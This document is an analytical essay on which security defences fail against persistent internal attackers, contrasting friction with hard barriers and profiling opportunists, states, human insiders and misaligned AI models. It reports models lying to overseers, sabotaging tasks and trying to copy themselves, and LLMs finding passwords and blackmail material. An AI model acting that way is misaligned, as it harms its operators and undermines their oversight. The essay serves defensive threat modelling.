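# Which Security Defences Fail Against a Persistent Internal Adversary

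## Two kinds of attacker and two kinds of defence

A security defence can either make an attack impossible or make it so slow, expensive or tedious that the attacker gives up. Much everyday protection, from bicycle locks to awkward login procedures, works the second way, and whether that is safe depends on the attacker.

Suppose a thief walks down a street trying car doors. He wants something he can sell, and any car will do. If a car is locked, he would have to break a window and make noise, and the next car may be open, so he moves on. The lock has protected the car even though he could have got in. Now suppose an employee wants one particular file from her firm's archive, and she has a key. If the archive shuts at six, she comes back the next morning. If the file is in one of four hundred unlabelled boxes, the thief would give up within minutes, but she can open five boxes a week during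 her lunch breaks and see them all in about a year and a half.

### Opportunists, insiders and states

A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they already have access to. In a textbook chapter on security, the computer scientist Fred Schneider advises deciding on the threats before designing any defence, because a designer who works in the other order may build a system that resists the wrong adversary. Schneider ranks attackers largely by their funding, talent, time and organisational support, but adds that motivation can substitute for funding. The employee in the archive, for example, has almost no budget but is motivated to get the file.

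The thief is an *opportunist*, an attacker who wants a profit from any target and moves on when one becomes too difficult or expensive to attack. The employee is a *persistent adversary*, an attacker with a fixed target who keeps trying even as the attack becomes more difficult or expensive. Persistence is distinct from wealth and skill. A clerk with a grievance may keep trying for years to attack a target that a rich criminal gang may drop as soon as it looks unprofitable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the research organisation RAND of how to protect the learned parameters of AI models from theft, considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals, often after money, to well-resourced state operations. These attackers differ mostly in capacity.

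An *insider* is a person or AI system with legitimate access to the thing under protection. The term does not imply wrongdoing. NPSA, the British authority on protective security, used to define an insider as someone who exploits legitimate access or intends to. In May 2023 it switched to a definition based on access alone, which covers anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It now uses "insider threat" only for insiders who intend harm or are likely to cause it. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also starts from authorised access and includes both careless and malicious harm.

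The neutral definition is more useful for judging defences, because an organisation can usually find out who has access but usually not who means harm. Someone who starts out harmless may also become a threat later, as happened in the vast majority of documented insider cases, according to the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024). A persistent internal adversary combines an insider's access with a fixed aim. Carelessness is also a real problem, but a careless person does not keep trying to get past a defence.

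An insider can also be a *misaligned model*, an AI model that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that such a model meets both conditions in the usual American account of insider risk: it has authorised access, and it can do damage, whether or not the damage counts as intentional. A threat model therefore only needs to assume that the AI's behaviour keeps heading towards the same unintended result when something gets in the way, without settling whether the AI "wants" anything.

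A *state actor* is a government service, or a group working for one, that chooses its targets for strategic reasons. Unlike the employee and the AI model, it starts as an outsider. It becomes internal by recruiting someone who already has access, placing its own person in a job, or impersonating an insider, for instance with a stolen account. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment 2026* (2026) describes an attempted recruitment in which a New Zealander advertised their security clearance on social media and a foreign state offered them a contract through a cover company. The person suspected the recruiter might not be genuine but continued the application because the salary was high.

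Strong outer defences can make this route more attractive. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that even where protection against remote attack is highly effective, an adversary may find an insider the most feasible way in. This is a form of *displacement*, in which an attacker responds to a defence by switching to another target or to another route to the same target. Switching targets leaves the first one safe, as when a thief moves on to the next car. But if a state gives up on an organisation's firewall and approaches its network administrator, the organisation is still the target and has gained much less than it thinks.

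### Denial and punishment

Around 1960, military strategists developed a vocabulary for discouraging attacks. In *Deterrence and Defense*, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) set out to connect deterring an attack with defending against one that comes anyway, which earlier writers had mostly treated separately. His distinction between two forms of deterrence is still the standard one. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens the attacker with harm that would outweigh any gain from the attack. *Deterrence by denial* makes the attack look likely to fail. Snyder's example of denial was an army able to block an enemy from taking territory (Snyder, 1960, quoted in Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023, *Beyond deterrence*).

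In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review, Swan explains denial using the example of car theft. Cameras, anti-theft devices and leaving nothing valuable on the seat all make thieves more likely to turn to easier targets.

Both forms of deterrence work by influencing an attacker's decision. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that military planners traditionally consider what an enemy can do, whereas deterrence tries to change what the enemy intends to do. An attacker whose intentions will not change is therefore a problem for both forms, however strong the defences look.

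*Deterrence by difficulty* is protection that works because the attacker decides the attack isn't worth the effort and stops. It belongs under denial because the obstacle itself demands that effort during the attack, and nobody has to catch the attacker afterwards or carry out a threat. It doesn't fit the category perfectly, because Snyder's blocking army makes success unlikely, while a tedious safeguard may only make the attack unpleasant and leave success almost certain for anyone who persists.

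That difference shows up when deterrence fails. Zilincik and Sweijs, drawing on Snyder, list as one advantage of denial that forces which deter this way are also useful for actual defence. For example, India stationed troops in difficult mountain terrain on its border with China. The troops did not deter an attack in September 1967, but the Chinese army made no inroads and withdrew. The unlabelled boxes in the archive provide very little defence once the employee has decided to search them, because they only affect when she finishes.

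### Friction and hard barriers

*Friction* is a defence that makes an attack slower or more tedious but still possible with the attacker's resources. A *hard barrier* removes the route of attack or makes it require more resources than the attacker could ever have. The same safeguard can be either, depending on the attacker's resources.

The difference between friction and a hard barrier is easy to calculate for passwords. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, passwords of four lower-case letters. Someone who types one guess every five seconds, without stopping, needs about 26 days to try them all. For a passer-by with ten minutes at an unattended keyboard, that is very nearly a hard barrier. A colleague who can try a few hundred a day without anyone noticing needs a few years at worst, so for her it is considerable friction. A program that can test a million guesses a second finishes in less than half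 a second. A password of twenty random lower-case letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a machine testing a trillion a second would need some 630 million years to try them all. No attacker has that long, so the longer password is a hard barrier against guessing.

A twenty-letter password is a hard barrier only against guessing. It does nothing against someone who reads it off a note stuck to the screen. Calling a defence a hard barrier therefore always requires stating which route it blocks, because a persistent adversary will look for others.

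Besides money and computing time, an attacker's budget includes patience, willingness to take risks, and the number of attempts she can make before somebody intervenes. That number depends on the *detection rate*, the chance that someone notices a single attempt and acts on it. An insider often has plenty of all three, because she has a reason to be in the building, her failed attempts can look like ordinary work, and she may have years to keep trying.

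Specialists disagree about which defences, if any, would stop the most capable attackers. RAND sorted protective measures into five levels according to the attackers they could plausibly stop, and judged in 2024 that the top level, meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, was not yet achievable. Some of the experts it consulted thought that measures two levels lower would suffice against everyone, while others thought that no system could significantly hinder such an operation. On the latter view, every defence is friction to a sufficiently determined great power. That may be too pessimistic, but it shows why calling a defence a "hard barrier" is incomplete without naming the attacker.

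### What a reviewer has to ask

Anyone judging a set of defences has to determine whether each one stops the attack or persuades the attacker to stop.

People who guard nuclear sites have drawn much the same distinction for years. *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, gives two ways to prevent theft and sabotage. One is to deter the adversary with a system that looks "too difficult to defeat". The other is to defeat the adversary, which takes detection, delay and a response force that arrives in time. The speaker's notes allude to the old joke about a hunter who doesn't have to outrun the bear, only the other hunter. This is sound advice against opportunists, who will look for an easier target, but not against the employee in the archive, who has already chosen one.

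According to the same slides, the main difficulty with relying on deterrence is that nobody can measure it. Ten years without an incident are equally consistent with a safeguard that would have stopped any attack, one that deterred a few opportunists but never faced a determined attacker, and one that nobody tried to defeat. So the reviewer cannot answer their question from a good record. They have to imagine an attacker who is not deterred and work out what happens next.

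Some of the archive's defences are easy to classify. An approval form that any member of staff can fill in works by persuasion, and so do the unlabelled boxes. A second lock stops the employee for as long as the colleague who holds the key refuses to open it for her. Moving the file to a building she cannot enter also stops her, at least by that route.

A camera is harder to classify because it blocks nothing by itself. If a guard watches the picture and can reach the archive before she leaves, the camera is part of a system that stops the attack. Even the boxes help in such a system, because they delay her while the guard is on the way. If the recording only helps to identify her afterwards, the camera deters through the threat of punishment. That might well deter an employee with a career to lose, but it may not deter an agent who expects to be out of the country by the weekend. The same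 safeguard can therefore work against one attacker and fail against another, which is a good reason to write down the threat model first.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service points out that very few employees ever become a threat. An organisation could therefore build its defences mainly against outsiders, trust its staff, and accept the remaining risk. Two developments have made that trade-off look worse.

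AI models have gained a great deal of access, and Pistillo and colleagues list what changed in the US military alone within about six months. The models now run on its classified networks. GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users, and AI agents that staff build on the platform may work with the defence department's most sensitive unclassified data. These figures describe one country's defence establishment and don't show how exposed an ordinary company is. But a company that lets a coding agent read and change its software has made the same sort of decision on a smaller scale.

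Tedious work also takes less human effort than it used to. The archive's boxes protected the file, to the extent that they did, because opening boxes is dull and takes a person's time. An AI agent can work through the digital equivalent with little effort and without getting bored. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) warned that defences built on friction lose much of their effect against this kind of adversary. Human attackers can use the same tools. If a tedious step takes a thief almost no effort, he has less reason to move on to the next car, so some friction that used to work on opportunists may stop working on them too.

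It is far less clear how likely a deployed model is to turn its access against its owners. In research settings, models have lied to their overseers, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues concede that behaviour in tests built to provoke it may not carry over to ordinary use. They were writing in June, before that summer's incidents, but could already point to occasional anomalies outside the laboratory. They still call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This overstates their evidence, which establishes access and capability much better than frequency. Frequency matters for deciding how much to spend, but it does not affect whether a particular safeguard would hold if a model did keep trying. Most of the American insider-risk rules that might have prompted someone to check this were written for "a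 person".

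## Why higher costs stop most outside attackers

Friction works well against outsiders who want money, often much better than a list of its weaknesses would suggest. Cormac Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* explains this with an economic argument. It starts from the observation that most internet users neglect most of the precautions experts recommend, yet most of them come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 41% shared passwords with others. Yet estimates from the same period put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%.

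Higher costs stop most outside attackers partly because there are too few attackers to pursue every user. The traditional threat model assumes that every user faces an attacker who tries one method after another until something works. When Herley wrote, the internet had about two billion users. Even if there had been two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, each would have had a thousand users to attack. Attackers therefore have to choose their targets, and those motivated by money choose by profit.

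### The profit condition

Herley writes the attacker's constraint as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is the average cost. The average covers failed attempts too, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash.

Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calculates when it is profitable to attack a whole population. Suppose a fraction d of N people are *viable* targets, meaning that an attack on them would succeed and make a profit. The attacker makes a net profit of G from each viable target and loses C on each of the others. Attacking everyone earns N × [dG − (1 − d)C], which is positive only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred is viable, the net profit from a success must be more than 99 times the loss from a failure.

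When an attacker's margins are thin, a small obstacle can be enough to stop him. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and a success nets $120. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, he makes $120 once and loses $1 ninety-nine times, for a profit of $21. A precaution that adds 25 cents of work to each attempt reduces the gain from the success to $119.75 and raises the losses from the failures to $123.75, leaving him $4 down. Every attack is still possible, and the one viable victim is as gullible as before, but the attacker no longer has a reason to continue.

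Taking money from an account is often harder than getting into it. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs accomplices who will pass the money on in a form the bank cannot recall, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley reports that a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners just $2.7 million. He contrasts this with attackers who want the file or password itself and are finished once they get in. The employee in the archive is one of these attackers, so the difficulty of turning access into money does not protect the file from her.

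### Finding the right victim

Herley calls an attack *scalable* if attacking twice as many targets costs far less than twice as much, or C(2N) ≪ 2C(N). Spam is the obvious example. Everyone receives scalable attacks and has to defend against them, but they fall into a few types, and an attack on millions of people is easy to notice.

Most kinds of attack are *non-scalable*, meaning that their cost rises in proportion to the number of people attacked. These include any attack that requires research on the victim, a long conversation or physical presence. Attacking everyone this way would cost too much, so the attacker has to work out in advance who is worth attacking.

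Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target and that the attacker needs at least 1 in 20 attacks to succeed. He has to find a visible sign, such as an address or a job title, that picks out people with a 1 in 20 chance of being viable. By Bayes' theorem, the sign must be roughly (1/20) ÷ (1/10,000) = 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else. In a city of a million people, 100 would be viable. If half of those showed the sign, only about a thousand of the other 999,900 residents could show it too before the attacker's success rate fell below 1 in 20.

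Attackers rarely have reliable signs of which targets are viable. Herley compares their problem to mammograms, which pick up about 94% of true cases and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients. Even after decades of research, with millions of examples to learn from, a positive result is only 14.5 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. The criminal has far fewer examples, and he can only collect more by paying for attacks that mostly fail. He leaves most viable targets alone because he can't tell who they are. In Herley's calculations, a tenfold drop in viable targets' share of the population can cut the number of victims a thousandfold.

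This also explains why some fraudsters tell implausible stories about Nigerian fortunes. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to a long correspondence, so the sender uses an absurd story to put off everyone except the people who are likely to pay.

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley adds that targeting individuals is profitable only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. An insider often already knows who holds the value. The archive employee doesn't have to search a population for a promising firm, because she already works at one and knows which file she wants.

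### Why careless people benefit from everyone else's care

People in security often say that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley accept this for one attacker with one victim. He compares the methods he could use against her and picks the one with the best chance of success for its cost, which is her weakest link. An attacker who works on a crowd has to pick a method that pays across all of them. His expected profit from it is

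(1 − S) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the method, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, C(N) is the cost of reaching N people, and S is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway. Each precaution someone takes lowers one of the pᵢ, so the attacker faces the *sum of effort* of all N people. If that makes the method unprofitable, he drops it, which also protects the people who took no precautions.

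Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of users do so, 1% have a dog whose name a program could find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program could find. If these are independent, the attack works on one user in a million. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same accounts and share the proceeds. With $100 in each account, each criminal can expect to make one dollar from attacking a million users.

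A dog's name is a weak password, but it can survive because too few people make the same mistake for outside attackers to profit from exploiting it. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a bad habit is matters at least as much as how bad it is. This doesn't protect the user from a colleague who knows the dog's name.

### Attackers who avoid work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related idea on records of real attacks. They started from the economics of *exploits*, code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. An exploit is expensive to write but cheap to reuse, and it loses value as people update their machines. If a fraction θ of N machines has the flaw at the start and owners fix it at a rate λ, then Nθe^(−λt) machines remain open to the exploit at time t.

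An attacker who dislikes unnecessary work keeps using the old exploit until a new one would earn him more. He waits longer if the new one is expensive to write, and switches sooner if it would reach many machines that the old one could not. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of the same program would reach no new machines, so he should ignore that flaw.

To check this, Allodi and colleagues used data from the security company Symantec on more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. They compared pairs of successive attacks on similar systems to see whether both used the same flaw. Reuse of the same flaw was the most common pattern in all four categories of software. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% relied on the same exploit. Attackers also preferred flaws that took little skill to exploit, and with one exception they used only one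 exploit on a large scale for each software version.

The exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two flaws. The code for the second was essentially the code for the first, rearranged and with different variable names, so it took almost no work to write. This fits the theory well. It also suggests that attackers had ignored other known flaws because of the work involved, and would use them if they no longer had to do that work.

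The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit, and for server software the predicted ranking of second flaws was too close to call. Allodi and colleagues also admit that attackers may not be work-averse. Perhaps very few people could write good exploits and those few were busy, or perhaps criminals had trouble buying the components. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but in each of them attackers left usable flaws alone for years because effort was scarce.

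Allodi and colleagues conclude that if mass attackers use one flaw per version of a program, an organisation may do better to block that one attack than to install an update that disrupts its work. This could be sensible against the mass attackers they studied, whom they distinguish from groups that pursue a few valuable targets. But it leaves every other flaw in the program open to an attacker who wants that particular organisation's data.

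### Car thieves and displacement

Car theft offers better evidence of cause and effect, because a change in the law made only some cars harder to steal. From October 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the key. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) compared thefts of cars built before and after the change, using Dutch data from 1995 to 2008. In the published version, *The engine immobiliser*, they estimate that the device cut car theft by 40%, even after counting the extra thefts of unprotected cars. Preventing one theft meant fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700.

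Thieves did switch to older cars, and van Ours and Vollaard call the shift substantial during the first ten years. Nick Morgan and colleagues found a similar sequence when they compared several countries, according to a summary by Russell Webster, a writer on crime policy. Immobilisers had little effect on total theft while thieves could still find unprotected cars, but theft fell steeply once most cars had the device. Many thieves apparently switched targets while that was easy, then stopped stealing cars.

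Other car thieves did not stop, and although the immobiliser was close to impossible to defeat in its first years, some managed it after about a decade. Van Ours and Vollaard note that this took considerable preparation and technical knowledge, which put it out of reach of occasional thieves in particular. So the same cheap device could keep out joyriders permanently and professionals for about ten years.

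Displacement is less common than many people assume. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Of 574 observations, 26% showed displacement, while 27% showed crime also falling among targets or places the measure did not cover. Where displacement happened, it tended to be smaller than the gain from the measure.

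These percentages are rough. In *Appendix A*, the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. An evaluation can also miss offenders who move somewhere nobody is measuring. Still, the review is good evidence that making a crime harder prevents some of it outright, and that many offenders don't simply commit it elsewhere. The 26% figure counts observations across many projects, most of them about crimes in which one target is much like another, so it doesn't imply that a determined insider has a 74% chance of giving up.

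### How AI changes the attacker's costs

The argument so far depends on how much attackers have to spend, and AI is changing that. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a model close to Herley's, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit. Attackers have had to choose between making the same crude attack on millions of people and working carefully on one rich target. Little-used software has also been fairly safe, because attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times less.

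Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models let an attacker target many victims and still tailor the attack to each one, because a model can read each victim's files and identify what is valuable in them. They tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, with a little under 70% of its hits correct. A language model cost roughly $60 to $100 and found more than 600, with over 95% correct. They estimated that the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that weeding out false hits cost nothing. Without human help, a model also found an executive's affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use.

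A model's mistakes matter less in attacks than in most jobs. If 10% of attacks fail because the model reported flaws that don't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of his income. Carlini and colleagues did not expect much benefit for states, which already had the resources they needed, and at the time models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Models have improved a good deal since, but the argument about cost never depended on their beating experts.

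Lower costs make Herley's search problem much easier. Suppose the attacker who needed 1 success in 20, and a sign 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest, cuts his cost per attempt a hundredfold while the gain stays the same. He now needs only 1 success in 2,000, and the sign has to be just 5 times as common. A sign as accurate as a mammogram would be more than enough. If his costs then fall by another factor of five, he breaks even by attacking people at random.

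*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same prediction about tailored attacks, which used to be too expensive to prepare for each victim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attacks with and without AI by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes. The total generally rises with AI, partly because people who would not have tried before become attackers. In the scenario of espionage by the most capable attackers, however, the estimated number of attacks falls slightly with current AI. These estimates come from models, so they can't settle much, but they fit the idea that cost never held such attackers back.

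In the theoretical model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender chooses how much to invest and an attacker then decides how hard to try. Once the attacker's cost passes a threshold, basic defences deter the attacker and the defender has no reason to buy more. Below the threshold, the defender does best to spend substantial money on ending break-ins sooner. In one comparison, this cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 model time units and lowered the defender's total costs. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), also a theoretical paper, adds that attackers can use cheap AI to adapt to whatever the defender has installed, so each further dollar of defence buys less. Defenders can recover some of this loss, but not all of it, by attacking their own systems first.

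### Where the argument stops applying

Herley acknowledges the main limit of his argument. If the gain is infinite or the cost is zero, the profit condition rules out no attacks, and the defender can't safely neglect any weakness. He thinks neither ever quite happens, because no asset is infinitely valuable and, if any attack were truly free, spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

Higher costs can stop criminals who want money, but they may barely constrain an attacker with much more to gain. Suppose a secret is worth $10 million to a foreign government and an attempt to get it costs $10,000. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than 1 in 1,000. A defence that makes it ten times as expensive only raises that threshold to 1 in 100. By contrast, a 25-cent increase was enough to put the fraudster with the $1 attack out of business.

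An insider can avoid most of the costs that an outside attacker faces. The archive employee draws her salary while she searches, and the firm gave her the key. A misaligned model runs on computers that its operator pays for. Neither has to find a victim, break in from outside or turn the result into cash, which are the main costs in Herley's account. The main remaining deterrent is the risk of being caught and penalised, which has little to do with how tedious the attack is.

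The argument also depends on the attacker having alternatives. Florêncio and Herley point out that an attack may never appear because another pays better. Researchers had found a weakness in European chip-and-PIN cards, for example, but thieves had little reason to exploit it while American cards without that protection worked in the same shops. In a street full of cars, each worth €500 to a thief, €50 worth of extra trouble on one car is enough to make him move to the next. If it is the only car he can reach, the trouble has to cost him €500 before he gives up. And if he wants the documents in its glove compartment, the owner cannot tell from the car's price how much trouble would be enough to stop him.

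In the published version of *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley writes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted". He and Florêncio don't apply such reasoning to attackers who know their victim, who act out of revenge or curiosity, or who want one person's assets in particular, or to the well-resourced groups known as advanced persistent threats. An employee with a grievance falls under several of these exclusions, even if no foreign government is paying her.

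## Describing the attacker: outsiders, states, employees and AI models

Herley's profit condition uses only two numbers, what an attack earns and what it costs. These aren't enough to describe an attacker who wants something other than money or doesn't bear the cost. A defender who may face such an attacker needs a fuller profile with eight entries: aim, budget, patience, access, knowledge of the defences, number of attempts, exposure to punishment, and who pays for the attempts.

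### The eight entries

An attacker's *aim* is the result she wants, along with any substitute she would accept. The car thief will accept any car, but the archive employee wants only her file. The exact object matters too. RAND studied the theft of model weights, the learned parameters of an AI model, and assumed that they would fill terabytes of storage, which makes copying them easier to notice. Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which a researcher can sometimes pass on in a short conversation. A cap on the amount of data leaving the building might stop the theft of weights, but it would not stop someone from passing on know-how this way.

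*Budget* covers money, equipment and skilled people, and *patience* is how long the attacker will keep going. The two often rise together, because a rich organisation can pay people to wait. But they need separate entries because the archive employee has a lot of patience and almost no money.

*Access* is what the attacker can already reach without breaking in. *Knowledge of the defences* includes which doors have alarms and which alarms nobody answers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American guidance sometimes treats an insider's "special understanding" of an organisation as part of her authorised access. A profile works better if it keeps the two separate, because someone who resigns hands back her pass but remembers the guards' routine. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could use former employees.

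The *number of attempts* an attacker gets before somebody stops her depends on the route she takes. An employee may be able to open five boxes a week for years, but can probably offer the guard a bribe only once.

*Exposure to punishment* is what the attacker stands to lose if someone catches her. The last entry, *who pays for the attempts*, matters because deterrence by difficulty works by making an attack expensive, and it fails if somebody else pays.

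The table profiles four attackers. The budgets and times for outsiders follow RAND's categories, which the next part explains. The other entries are judgements about typical cases, and reviewers should replace them with facts about their own organisation where they can.

| | Opportunist | State actor | Human insider | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Profit from any target | A chosen secret or system | A particular file, money or revenge | An unintended result that its behaviour keeps heading towards |
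| **Budget** | Up to about $10,000 | Up to $10 million for a standard operation and $1 billion for a top priority | Little money, but paid hours in the building | The computing time and tools that come with its job |
| **Patience** | Days or weeks | A year or more | Years, while she keeps her job | No boredom; one run may be short, but later runs can head the same way |
| **Access** | None | None until it recruits, places or impersonates an insider | Whatever her job requires, and often more | Whatever its operator grants, which may be very broad |
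| **Knowledge of the defences** | Common weaknesses | Research on the particular target | Daily experience of what colleagues check | Any documents and code it can read, plus published cases in its training data |
| **Number of attempts** | Many targets, few tries at each | Many, by several routes | Few if a try looks suspicious, many if it looks like work | Possibly thousands a day across all copies |
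| **Exposure to punishment** | Arrest, if the police can reach him | Slight for officers abroad, heavy for a recruited insider | Job, career and liberty | No legal penalty; the operator can withdraw or retrain it |
| **Who pays** | The attacker | The state | Largely her employer | Usually the defender |

Friction works best on an attacker who would accept another target, loses patience quickly and spends his own resources on each attempt. Only the opportunist fits that description. The human insider has the most to lose from getting caught, so measures that expose her may work where tedious ones don't. The model's column is the least certain of the four, partly because its entries depend heavily on how the operator has set up the model.

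### What a state can spend

RAND's 2024 study divides attacks into five categories of *operational capacity*, based on the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. RAND developed the categories with the help of experts, after interviewing 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. It describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026.

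| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies and, with far less money but much more access, insiders |
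| 4. Standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The top two categories also include resources that no criminal can buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable countries can mount more than a hundred operations in the fourth category every year. A hundred operations at the full $10 million each would cost $1 billion, which is well within reach of a large state. According to RAND, the US Department of Defense alone set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Even North Korea may spend between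 $400 million and $800 million a year.

Budgets can still understate what a state can do. RAND warns against judging a system's security by the price of breaking into it, because a state can use the same tool many times. Suppose it costs $500,000 to develop a way into a popular web browser. A criminal who needs it for one job has to earn back the whole sum from that job. A state that uses it against fifty targets has spent $10,000 on each. An attacker who paid for the tool years ago may therefore spend very little to break into one more system, even if its defences look expensive to defeat.

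States are also patient. Most intrusions by the best-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a profile based on published incidents will probably understate how active and capable states are.

The categories are less helpful for describing insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the original explanation for placing them alongside criminal syndicates, that a robust defence against either requires a similar investment. This grouping is reasonable for planning a security budget but misleading as a ranking, because RAND defines each category as having all the capacities of the ones below it. A senior researcher has a login that a gang with a million dollars lacks, but she doesn't have the gang's money. A state that recruits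 her has her access as well as its own money and specialists. An organisation that can stop the gang and the researcher separately may still fail against an attacker with both money and inside access.

The figures may also become outdated, because they measure what an attacker spends on an operation, and $10,000 now buys much more automated work than it did in 2024. They are still useful for telling attackers apart, but a reviewer should be wary of assuming that a $10,000 attacker can do only what one could do two years ago.

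### Mossad or not Mossad

In a well-known computer security joke, *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and "not-Mossad". Mickens writes that a good password and the sense to ignore suspicious emails will probably protect you from not-Mossad, but that nothing will protect you from Mossad, not even magical amulets or faking your own death and moving into a submarine.

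Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, complained that his colleagues studied exotic attacks while ordinary people still had no good way to choose passwords. This is sound advice on where to put effort, and Herley's work supports it. Mickens is also close to right about a great power's highest-priority operations, which RAND thought nobody could yet withstand.

A state can be interested in an organisation without making it one of its few top priorities. RAND's fourth level of protection is meant to stop most of the standard operations that leading states run by the hundred. If an organisation reaches that level, a state has to either put in much more effort or choose a different target. Some states will choose a different target, because they have many targets and a limited number of their best people.

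States do not depend mainly on methods that nobody else could use. RAND examined 38 ways of stealing model weights, and its experts judged only eight likely to be feasible for states but beyond everyone in the lower three categories. Much of what keeps out a gang therefore also helps against a state. Someone who takes the joke literally, and gives up on defence because a state might be interested, also loses protection against everyone else.

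More seriously, Mickens sorts attackers by power and leaves out access. The first threat in his table is a former boyfriend or girlfriend who breaks into your email to embarrass you, and he recommends a strong password. This attacker is weak by any of RAND's measures. But a former partner is after one particular person, may know the answers to your security questions, and may still have a tablet that is logged in to your account. A password that protects well against strangers won't stop a former partner from using that tablet.

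The archive employee and the misaligned model fit neither category. They lack a state's resources, but a good password won't stop them because the defender has already given them access.

### Leaving attackers out of scope

No organisation can defend against everyone, so its profile should name the attackers it does not expect to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is unusually explicit about which attackers the company's ASL-3 Security Standard had to prevent from stealing model weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

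The standard covered criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling anyone out. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, for example by compromising an insider, and about ten other groups with state-level resources. It explained that further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to these groups' ability to do harm.

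In a footnote, Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees to "basic" insider risk, excluding both "sophisticated" insiders and those whom a state had compromised. The distinction between basic and sophisticated depends mainly on access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it temporarily. By that definition, the archive employee is sophisticated simply because she has a key. Before the change took effect on 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's published record of changes (2026).

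The exclusion was honest and probably realistic, since it is hard to keep the weights from people who work with them every day. But it left out the internal attackers most likely to succeed. Anthropic's reason for excluding powerful states also doesn't apply well to a disgruntled engineer. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a stolen model, but an engineer could publish the model for people without such scientists.

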